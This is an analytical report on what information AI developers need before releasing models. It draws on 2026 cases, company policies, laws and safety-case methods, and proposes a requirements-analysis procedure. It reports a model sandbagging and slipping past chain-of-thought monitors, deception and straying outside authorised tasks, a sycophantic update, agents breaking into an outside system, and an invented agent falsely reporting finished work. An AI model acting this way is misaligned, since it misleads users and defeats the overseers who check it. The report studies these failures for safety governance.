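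When OpenAI released Astra, AISI was still running experiments to find out how much the simulation mattered, according to the model's system card. OpenAI could have had a fuller answer by waiting less than four weeks. It might still have released the model, because its safeguards were designed to block this behaviour, but it would have had less reason to call Astra better aligned.

### Accepting a model that is harder to monitor

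OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it would be harder to monitor than Sol. One of the company's main ways to catch misbehaviour is to have software read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra writes less reasoning than Sol and is better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly did badly on purpose.

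AISI found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that would take about four minutes. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also ran out of time to test whether Astra could avoid monitoring while working as an agent, so the decision-makers knew that this question was unanswered too.

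OpenAI gave two main reasons for going ahead: Astra evaded monitoring mostly when told to, and in alignment tests it respected restrictions more than Sol did. Monitors also did much better when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and in one test they caught every attack on the decoy.

The second reason relies on the alignment tests, and the loss of monitoring weakens those too, because good behaviour in a test is less convincing if the model can hide what it is doing. There is little evidence that Astra hid anything of its own accord. But in one experiment it wrote less reasoning merely because OpenAI mentioned the monitor, and some of its attacks then got past a monitor that read only the reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another post on LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's better behaviour may be a warning sign.

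OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. The system card does not say what the limit is. If no one sets it before the next model's results arrive, decision-makers who want to launch could easily choose a limit that those results meet.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On the day AISI published its report, Reuters wrote in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

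In this case the company knew what it needed to find out, had tests that could measure it, and changed its plans because of the results. As of April 2025, OpenAI's deception tests had rarely blocked a release. Seventeen months later, a model's deceptiveness apparently helped stop its release, which suggests that the promise OpenAI made after GPT-4o had some effect.

OpenAI probably also gave up less with this decision than it would have by holding back the first Astra, because customers already had a very capable model and would miss only an improvement, not a whole new generation. According to the LessWrong post on the system card, GPT-6.1 could be trained largely within a week. If that is right, a replacement could be ready soon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bad results are more likely to change a release decision when holding the model back is tolerable, so this case does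 not show that the same findings would have stopped the September launch.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which must apply for access. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the public version as Anthropic's most capable model for technical work.

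Both versions use the same underlying model, so a test of its raw abilities cannot explain why only one is open to everyone. A high hacking score is a reason to restrict access, but only evidence about the safeguards can justify lifting the restriction. Anthropic had made a similar decision in June about an earlier pair of models. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes one base model with conservative safeguards for the public and fewer restrictions for a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind. The model had not become less dangerous since then, so Anthropic must have changed its decision because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

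Decision-makers need different information for the two kinds of access. For Fable, they need to know how often the safeguards block harmless work, as well as how well they resist attack. The blocked work is easy to neglect because it looks like a matter of convenience. Anthropic says its later revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduced false alarms. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted. Both companies seem to have accepted this interference with legitimate work at first so they could release sooner.

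The questions about Mythos are much the same as those about the fifty security firms. At least one developer has considered stolen passwords, since OpenAI's system card for Astra lists compromised accounts among trusted users as a danger its safeguards have to cover. That is a good start, but a decision-maker would still need to know how long it would take to detect a compromised account.

### Needs nobody saw and needs that lost

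Some of these gaps existed because nobody involved in the decision had thought of the question. In other cases, people knew about the problem but cared more about something else, or did not wait for the answer.

| What decision-makers needed to know | Who had seen the need beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How much people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice | Apparently nobody involved in the decision | It became clear after the release |
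| Whether the GPT-4o update was sycophantic | Staff who had discussed the risk, but no release test covered it | Good trial results outweighed the testers' unease |
| What agents would do to outside systems when a hacking test was too hard | AISI, in part | OpenAI built tests for it after the break-in |
| How Astra compared with Sol in AISI's simulation | Probably AISI and OpenAI, since follow-up work was under way | OpenAI released the model before the report came out |
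| Whether monitors could still catch Astra misbehaving | OpenAI and AISI | The results were worse, and OpenAI accepted them |
| Whether GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its tasks | OpenAI | The results helped to stop the release |

Only the first and third rows look much like unperceived needs, and even there it is hard to establish that nobody perceived them. An engineer may have warned of a break-in months earlier in a message that OpenAI has never published. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios in August that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem had apparently gone on longer and been more widespread than they first thought. This suggests that there were signs of it to find.

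An analyst could have helped most with those two rows, by asking how people use the product and what stops an agent that cannot finish its task. Better analysis would have helped less with the others. For GPT-4o, someone needed the authority to delay a launch because of a vague impression. For Astra, OpenAI would have needed to decide in advance how much loss of monitoring was too much and which outside results it would wait for. Releasing a model despite a known risk is not necessarily a mistake, since every release involves some risk and delay has drawbacks too. But the decision is harder to defend when the people making it cannot say what result would have changed their minds.

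Several of the new requirements came from earlier incidents. OpenAI added its sycophancy tests after GPT-4o flattered people, and its decoy test after agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI designed its simulation around recent attacks. It considers earlier incidents a valuable guide and thinks its method could find many more related failures, but says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still an urgent and unsolved problem.

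## What information do company policies and laws require, and what do they leave out?

Company policies and laws are meant to establish, before anything goes wrong, what a developer has to find out. An analyst can read them as lists of information requirements, checking each clause for who must know what, by when and how reliably. Most clauses state clearly what must be known, but few specify how reliable the answer has to be, and some allow it to arrive after the release.

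The main rules include both voluntary commitments and laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the accord that several developers signed at the White House in September 2026 are voluntary. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's legal duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

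### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic begins a Risk Report by explaining how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. It describes each one as a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to a particular kind of disaster. For each AI model covered, it then presents evidence about what the model can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards work. From this it estimates the remaining risk, for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

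System cards usually describe the evidence and the safeguards but not the last two steps. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the addition. They knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover at least three kinds of threat: chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and the automation of research. It does not require them to cover hacking, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped its references to cyber operations in the February 2026 rewrite without explaining why. A developer with the same policy could therefore publish a complete Risk Report on the agent for the fifty security firms without mentioning stolen accounts. Anthropic can add other threats, and it does restrict its models' hacking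 abilities. But the option to add a threat does little to help when nobody has noticed that decision-makers need information about it.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies already create, it must also report what it knows about those competitors. Under the same policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that would soon have one had contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether either condition is met.

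The most unusual requirement is a review of past decisions. Anthropic must report where its safeguards departed from what it described in the previous report. It must also discuss whether decisions it made between reports to use certain models internally still look reasonable. Ackoff made a similar proposal in 1967, to record every decision with its predicted outcome. The policy doesn't require a similar review of public launches, where it would be just as useful.

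### Eleven months without a filter

This backward look can reveal long-running failures, as it did in the August 2026 Risk Report. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of alerts, so staff would have had no sign of the problem. About 50,000 contractors had used the platforms, for nearly 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that recruited them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated criminal.

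Anthropic had a model search the exchanges afterwards. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. People read the other 62 and a sample of the red-teaming exchanges. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmful or an innocent purpose.

The gap opened in May 2025, and the filters were still off when Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026. The company says it discovered the problem after that report. A requirement to describe safeguards and discuss their effectiveness was evidently not enough to uncover it. A team can meet that requirement with good evidence of how well a filter resists attack, without showing that the filter is running everywhere. An analyst who considered how blocking dangerous answers depends on the routes by which people reach the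 model would have had a reason to check each route.

Anthropic fixed the fault and also concluded that other, undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely. It raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". This is one of the few published cases of a developer adjusting a risk estimate to account for problems it has not identified.

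### Can outsiders tell whether the information is adequate?

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers judge whether a Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks and whether its reasoning is sound. They also identify claims they disagree with, recommend further ways to reduce risk, and comment on whether the company has redacted too much of the public version.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found an early report on Claude Opus 4.6 fairly informative. METR, one of the independent assessors that later signed an agreement with OpenAI, considered the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places.

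METR (2026) also reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The information was adequate for the question Anthropic had asked, but the report left out this related question.

By November the missing question had become pressing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports on METR's companion study, which estimated that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice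 as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. METR had raised the possibility of such a speed-up about half a year earlier. Anthropic's researchers may well have discussed it too, but it was an outsider who pointed out that the company's argument did not address the speed-up.

A reviewer's findings depend on what the company lets them see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the company's report can check whether its evidence supports its claims, but they are unlikely to discover a problem its writers don't know about, such as a switched-off filter.

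For the November study, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The company then blacked out the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary, so readers could not judge the conclusion. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a broader arrangement from October, under which six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. This arrangement gives them a much better chance of finding a question nobody has asked. But Mother Jones points out that such access, unlike a bank examiner's, still depends on the company's own policies.

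Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a report only if the company's oversight trust requests one, or if the report covers models that dramatically speed up research and the redactions would prevent an outside expert from judging the risk. Williams and Freund thought that without such a review, Anthropic would be evaluating its own work.

### OpenAI's framework and the two laws behind it

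OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI uses three tiers of ability to describe how dangerous a model could be in each area except manipulation, and sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. It treats the best performance its testers can get from a model as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since users may later find ways to get more from it.

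OpenAI's framework is less exact about how models behave. Its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation than testing it beforehand, and it defines manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations and elections. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update probably would not have counted as manipulation, so a company could have followed this framework fully and still released the update.

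When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it has to write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. For the fifty firms, the entry might be that the release is acceptable as long as the monitoring team can cut off a thief within an hour. The chief executive would then know to reconsider if the team couldn't do that, and she might also ask whether anyone had checked that it could respond as quickly on weekends.

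The requirement comes from the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under EU law. By the time a company puts one of the riskiest models on the European market, it must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead. The report must explain how the company made the decision and whether outside advice influenced it, and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The head of safety in the earlier example read such records to learn what a 98% pass rate did not show, although five might not have been enough.

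OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It must still update the report if it has reason to believe that the original grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. The UK AI Security Institute's result, 25 days after Astra's release, changed what people knew about the model's behaviour, though its abilities had stayed the same. A result like that would therefore lead to an update only if someone at OpenAI judged that it undermined the original grounds for accepting the risk.

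California's SB 53 is less detailed. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law thus requires companies to have a process for informing decision-makers, but lets the companies choose most of the information.

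Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the White House accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what to measure the companies against.

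### Safety cases

In a safety case, developers break the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims that evidence can support. British regulators have long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms, among other things. For an AI developer, the smaller claims that lack evidence show what information it still needs.

For the fifty firms, the claim might be that a thief with a stolen account could not do serious damage. It would hold if the agent takes about four hours to break in, the monitoring team cuts off thieves within one hour, and suspending an account stops an agent that is already running. Writing down these conditions would show the team that it had evidence for only the first. But someone has to think of account theft before the team can state the claim and break it into conditions.

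Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses this structure for the danger that its models have harmful goals. One of its eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training methods used, and the company's alignment tests. Some of these claims are quite weak by themselves. For example, Anthropic judges only that its training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment, and it relies on the four claims together.

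Another main claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning roughly that it has not overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. This claim should be included, since all the others depend on it. It is also the hardest to support, because a company that finds no further threats may have looked in the wrong places.

The engineer Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis Rismani and colleagues applied to AI, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

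In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases".

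Anthropic has taken some precautions against one-sidedness. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. The August report's limitations section lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to many of the company's internal messages, documents and code. Clubic reports that Claude found no claim it thought the writers knew to be false, but found one passage more reassuring than the full facts supported, because a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed.

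That is a useful finding from a 24-minute review, and few human reviewers could read so many internal messages. But the section is about whether models like Claude can be trusted, so Claude is an awkward choice of reviewer. Anthropic itself recommends that developers treat much of their key evidence as suspect once models become more capable, because a model could have tampered with it. Claude's review is good evidence of any fault it finds, but weak evidence that there are no others.

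### Standards for reporting evaluations

Readers of system cards often cannot tell how testers got a score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with *STREAM*, a reporting standard that initially covered tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow the standard report what each evaluation tests, how testers ran it, and how the results informed the developers' decisions. The standard comes with a three-page template and model answers, which should make it fairly easy to follow.

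*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports it compared left out crucial context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. Most of the regulations and frameworks it examined also lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

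Without this context, an executive could easily misread results such as the low rates of misbehaviour that Apollo Research found in Astra. The assessment was short, and the model often suspected it was being tested.

### Where the lists came from

These lists were compiled in quite different ways, but none was compiled by starting with a particular release decision and working out what could change it.

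| List | How its writers drew it up | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Company staff wrote it and revised it after using it and hearing from readers | Executives, the board, staff and the public |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Company staff described their practices so as to meet two laws | Regulators and the public |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts drafted it, with comments from more than 1,000 participants | The AI Office |
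| SB 53 | Legislators negotiated it after the governor vetoed an earlier bill and commissioned an expert report | The state and the public |
| *STREAM* | Researchers consulted 23 experts | Outside readers of model reports |
| *Audit Cards* | Researchers reviewed literature and governance frameworks and interviewed people in the field | Anyone relying on an audit |

Consulting experts is a form of asking people what they need, the first of Davis's four strategies, and it works well for dangers the experts already know. Revising last year's policy, his second strategy, carries over that policy's gaps. A safety case comes closest to deriving needs from the system itself, but its writers still choose which claim to support.

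As the last column shows, most of the lists are for people outside the company. They need a full description of how testers ran an evaluation because they have no other way to judge it. The chief executive can call the tester, and may have more use for one sentence about weekends than for ten pages of method. If the company briefs her with the public document, she gets answers to outsiders' questions. The public version may also leave out what she most needs, since details of the company's weak points are among the first things it would redact.

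### What the lists leave out

Neither a Risk Report nor the justification OpenAI writes has to include disagreement among employees. Anthropic does send internal feedback to the two officers who decide, and it gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object. Until July, it had promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. Both Anthropic's policy and SB 53 also provide for anonymous reports of serious concerns, with quarterly updates to directors. These channels suit an employee who has seen the company break its rules, but they are too slow and formal for a tester who, two days before a release, thinks something may be slightly wrong with the model.

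The lists also mostly cover tests that somebody ran. Anthropic must report its evaluations and their results, but it doesn't have to list the questions its experts wanted to answer and could not. A page headed "what we ran out of time for" would take an hour to write, and the chief executive would have learned from it about the missing weekend trials.

Company policies also leave out which result would change the decision, and this omission is harder to repair. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the right safeguards existed, except when competitors were going ahead without such safeguards. Anthropic dropped this implied promise in the February rewrite, and now it must explain its decision instead of following a rule set beforehand. OpenAI still sets scores in advance for dangerous abilities, but its final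 judgement draws on all the evidence, and much of its framework for a model's behaviour is unfinished.

Anyone who recommends fixed triggers should take Anthropic's reason for the change seriously. As Williams and Freund explain, the old rule gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the threshold, because that would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. The executive who fears blame avoids a test for the same reason. Writing down in advance what each result would trigger makes the decision clearer, but it also gives people more reason to avoid the test. A company could reduce this problem by having someone who wouldn't bear the consequences decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Williams and Freund suggest a related step, requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

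### The case for fixed lists

Despite these gaps, a developer that abandoned lists and analysed every release afresh would lose the ability to compare one release with the next. Readers could see that Anthropic's estimate of the biological risk had risen between February and August only because the company has to assess the same threat each time. If each report had covered only what interested its writers, the second could have omitted the threat without anybody noticing. Comparison between companies is valuable for the same reason, and is the main argument for a law or a shared standard instead of a dozen separate policies.

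Fixed lists also make it possible to tell when a company has broken its commitments. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. In others, testers had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in writing or make several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Without written requirements, neither the company nor outsiders would have had a commitment to check the testing against.

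The company extended its deadline from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because preset tests could miss new risks and its best tests changed too quickly. This suggests that a list of required information should specify the questions but not the tests used to answer them. For example, "How long would a thief keep access?" will still be a good question in two years, but the trial used to answer it today may be useless by then.

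A list of questions also needs room for issues it doesn't cover. Anthropic's list has an item for any other considerations that matter to the risk, but a company can satisfy that item by writing nothing. The item could instead require at least one entry from someone who did not draft the report.

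## How would an AI developer carry out the analysis and test it?

Even if a policy allows for questions it doesn't list, someone at the company has to find them. The procedure below combines established methods, most of them described in earlier sections. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on an AI release.

### The procedure

1. Write down the decision and its options. For the fifty security firms, the company could release the agent to all fifty, release it to five, delay, or keep it for its own staff. The chief executive confirms that these are the real options and says when she will choose.
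2. Read the papers from past decisions, including release reports, minutes, messages from launch week and reviews of anything that went wrong. The analyst notes what people asked for, what arrived too late, and what they learned only after the release.
3. Interview people who decide, advise and test. Dominguez and colleagues suggest interviewing in pairs, because one interviewer may catch a vague remark that the other misses. They also describe a "wagon wheel" interview, in which the analyst writes the person's name in the middle of a sheet, puts the people they talk to around it, and draws arrows for the information that passes between them. If nobody's sheet has an arrow from the monitoring team to the chief executive, findings may be getting lost there.
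4. Model the work with an abstraction hierarchy and a decision ladder, then combine each important action with the conditions in which someone might take it. The *STPA Primer*, a guide by Nancy Leveson, John Thomas and others to the hazard analysis that Rismani and colleagues applied to AI, uses the example of a train's doors. Opening them is safe or unsafe depending on whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Listing the conditions can also reveal a missing one. "Open" and "closed" look like a complete list until someone thinks of a door that is partly open.
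5. Assign each need to a role. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, provide a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, with interview questions for each role. They tried it on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their views. The early results were positive.
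6. Rank the needs by whether an answer could change the choice.
7. Write a specification for each need near the top, and show the list to people who did not help to make it.
8. Revisit the list after the release. When a radiotherapy team linked its list of possible failures to its incident reports for 15 months, it found 16 failures that the first analysis had missed, according to *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*.

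In the fourth step, analysts could keep tracing causes indefinitely. The *STPA Primer* recommends that they stop once they find a measure that would deal with the problem. For example, if the company is going to staff its alarms day and night anyway, the analyst doesn't have to list every reason an alarm might go off at night.

For the sixth step, many hospitals and engineering firms use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process, lists what could go wrong at each step, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three scores. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why the multiplication is unsound. The scores only put failures in order, so an 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and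 8 for difficulty of detection gets 192, the same as a much more severe one scored 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

It is simpler to ask how likely the answer is to change the chief executive's decision and, if she can put rough numbers on the outcomes, to calculate the value of the information.

### Time and people

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes how seven people at a British cancer centre listed and scored the possible failures in lung radiotherapy in about 30 hours of combined work. Nearly half of that time came from one person, who wrote the first draft. Other radiotherapy projects cited in the paper took between 30 and 258 hours. All these teams were analysing treatments they knew well. The *STPA Primer* describes a much longer analysis,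 in which two people spent three months on an American missile defence system.

A first analysis for an AI release would probably fall somewhere between the two. As a rough estimate, two analysts might need one week for the papers, two weeks for a dozen interviews, two weeks for the model and the ranking, and one week for the specifications. That is about 450 hours of their time, plus up to two hours from each person they interview. Dominguez and colleagues allow four to six hours to transcribe each hour of recording, but software can now do most of the transcription.

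Later analyses should be quicker because they can reuse earlier ones. In *One Work Analysis, Two Domains*, Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen reused an analysis of electricity repair workers for telecoms repair workers. The diagrams for the two jobs matched by 87% to 95%. The analysis produced 50 information requirements for the first job and 41 for the second, each with its source noted. But the two jobs were very similar. A company could probably update its analysis of one coding agent for the next in a week or so, but would save much less time going from a chatbot to an agent.

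An AI company's own staff could do the analysis. America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, taught the *STPA Primer*'s method to some of its employees in seminars and workshops, and those employees found real design flaws. They already knew other kinds of hazard analysis, which may have helped them learn this one. An AI company's security engineers might have the same advantage.

### A finished specification

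In another invented example, the security firms' agent writes a report for the client at the end of each task. A firm tells it to check 40 machines. It checks 31, then reports that the network is secure, so the client doesn't check the other nine.

The chief executive has not asked whether these reports are true. The company's tests count the weaknesses the agent finds, and the testers examine the results directly instead of relying on the agent's account. The hierarchy led the analyst to the question, because clients can fix their networks only if they know what the agent did, and they read only the report. An interview also led the analyst to it, when an evaluator mentioned that she never believes "all done" until she has opened the log.

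| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | In what share of tasks does the agent's report contain a false statement, or leave out an action, that would change what the client does next? |
| Source | The link from fixing weaknesses to the client's report; the interview with the evaluator |
| Acceptable evidence | 650 new tasks on copies of real networks, using the version the firms will get. At least 200 are impossible to finish. Testers compare every report with records that the agent has no permission to edit, and two people judge each mismatch separately |
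| Known weaknesses of the test | The agent may behave better if it suspects a test. The records show what it did, but not whether it had good grounds for calling a risk minor. Clients' networks are messier than the copies |
| Owner | The head of agent testing, who does not report to the training team |
| Deadline | Ten working days before the launch, while the company can still easily cut fifty firms to five |
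| Who receives it | The chief executive, who decides; the head of safety, who advises; the monitoring team, which would do any extra checking |
| Two or fewer serious false reports | Release to fifty firms, and check 100 real reports a month |
| Three to 13 | Release to five firms, and compare every report with the records before the client sees it |
| 14 or more, or any attempt to alter the records | No release until engineers have found and fixed the cause |
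| When to repeat the test | After any change to the model, its instructions or its tools |

The three outcomes follow Legara and colleagues' distinction between gaps that should block a deployment, gaps that should limit it to a pilot, and gaps that only need watching. In their example, uncertainty about whether data can legally be shared may stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators may only keep it small.

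The company chose 650 tasks because an agent that made serious false reports 1% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of making two or fewer in a test of that size. At 5,000 tasks a week, a 1% rate would still mean 50 serious false reports a week, and the chief executive may want a stricter limit. Before she picks the threshold, she should know that showing the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 tasks with no serious false reports.

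The test includes impossible tasks because an agent that cannot finish has the most reason to exaggerate. Many of the false reports will probably concern half-finished work. The agent may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did. The difference hardly matters to the client, but the engineers will need to know which it was, so the testers should record any sign that the agent knew its report was wrong.

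### Would the list have covered past incidents?

The company can test its method by withholding some past incidents from the analysts and checking whether their list would have covered them. Two studies in British hospitals did something similar.

In Shebl and colleagues' study, two hospital teams listed what could go wrong when staff gave patients either of two antibiotics. The researchers then checked the lists against three years of incident reports. The lists covered 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were doses that patients never received, which was the most common kind of incident in the records and one that any nurse on the ward could presumably have named.

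At the cancer centre, the list covered 25 of 38 incidents. Nine of the 13 it missed were delays or problems with appointments, so the team may have had a narrower idea of failure than the staff who filed the reports. Another was a technical fault that even the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

Neither test was fully blind, because the teams worked at the hospitals where the incidents happened and may have heard about some of them. Even so, their lists missed at least a third of the incidents. The tests also covered only incidents that people had reported voluntarily, so nobody knows how many unreported ones the lists would have missed.

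Leveson reports a better result for her own method. Two graduate students spent two weeks using it to analyse a nuclear plant and identified an accident that had happened there, which they had not known about. Four older methods missed it. This is only one accident, and Leveson has an interest in the outcome, but the test was blind.

To test the analysis, an AI company could pick ten problems from its past releases, give analysts only the documents that existed before each one, and check whether their lists of questions covered it. The company should limit the length of the lists, because a list of 500 questions would cover almost anything. It should also avoid famous incidents, such as GPT-4o flattering users, because analysts would already know about them. Ten problems is a small sample, so if the lists covered seven, the true rate of coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

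AI models could take the same test, and a model whose training data ended before an incident would be less likely than most analysts to know what happened. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether models can find missing questions. Claude's review of Anthropic's Risk Report found a passage that was too reassuring, but Claude was checking what people had written, which is a different skill from finding something that nobody thought to write.

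### Do two teams agree?

The two hospital teams studied the same two drugs in the same hospital group and described the process in much the same way. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. An AI company that relied on one team would therefore get a list that depended heavily on who was on that team.

The usual remedy is to combine the analysts' lists. *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram* (Cornelissen, McClure and colleagues, 2014) tested a technique from the third phase of cognitive work analysis on novices. Their individual results were average, but pooling them made the analysis more reliable and more accurate. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode) found that people did poorly alone, but their pooled results were significantly better. Both studies compared the results with a reference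 analysis, which may have had gaps. When an expert reviewed the "false alarms" in the second study, some seemed to be credible risks. The company should therefore hesitate to delete a question just because one analyst alone thought of it.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation for the hospital teams gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 possible failures. The teams found 83 between them, which leaves about 64 that neither listed.

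By this estimate, the two teams had found 56% of the failures, close to the 59% of incidents that their lists covered, though the match may be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total number of failures too low. Two analysts from the same AI company probably share many assumptions, so they should treat the estimated total as a minimum.

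### Would anyone notice a missing finding?

The company could also hold practice release meetings to test whether teams use the list. Several teams would get the same set of findings with one important result removed, such as the test of the agent's reports. Half the teams would have worked with the list beforehand. An observer would record which teams asked for the missing result before they decided.

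If the missing result is on the list, noticing its absence shows only that a team read the list. Another set of findings should therefore leave out something the list also omits, such as whether the firms' clients had agreed to let an AI agent into their networks. If teams with the list notice this gap less often than teams without it, the list is making them complacent. Some teams should get a complete set of findings. Otherwise, a team that always claims something is missing would get full marks.

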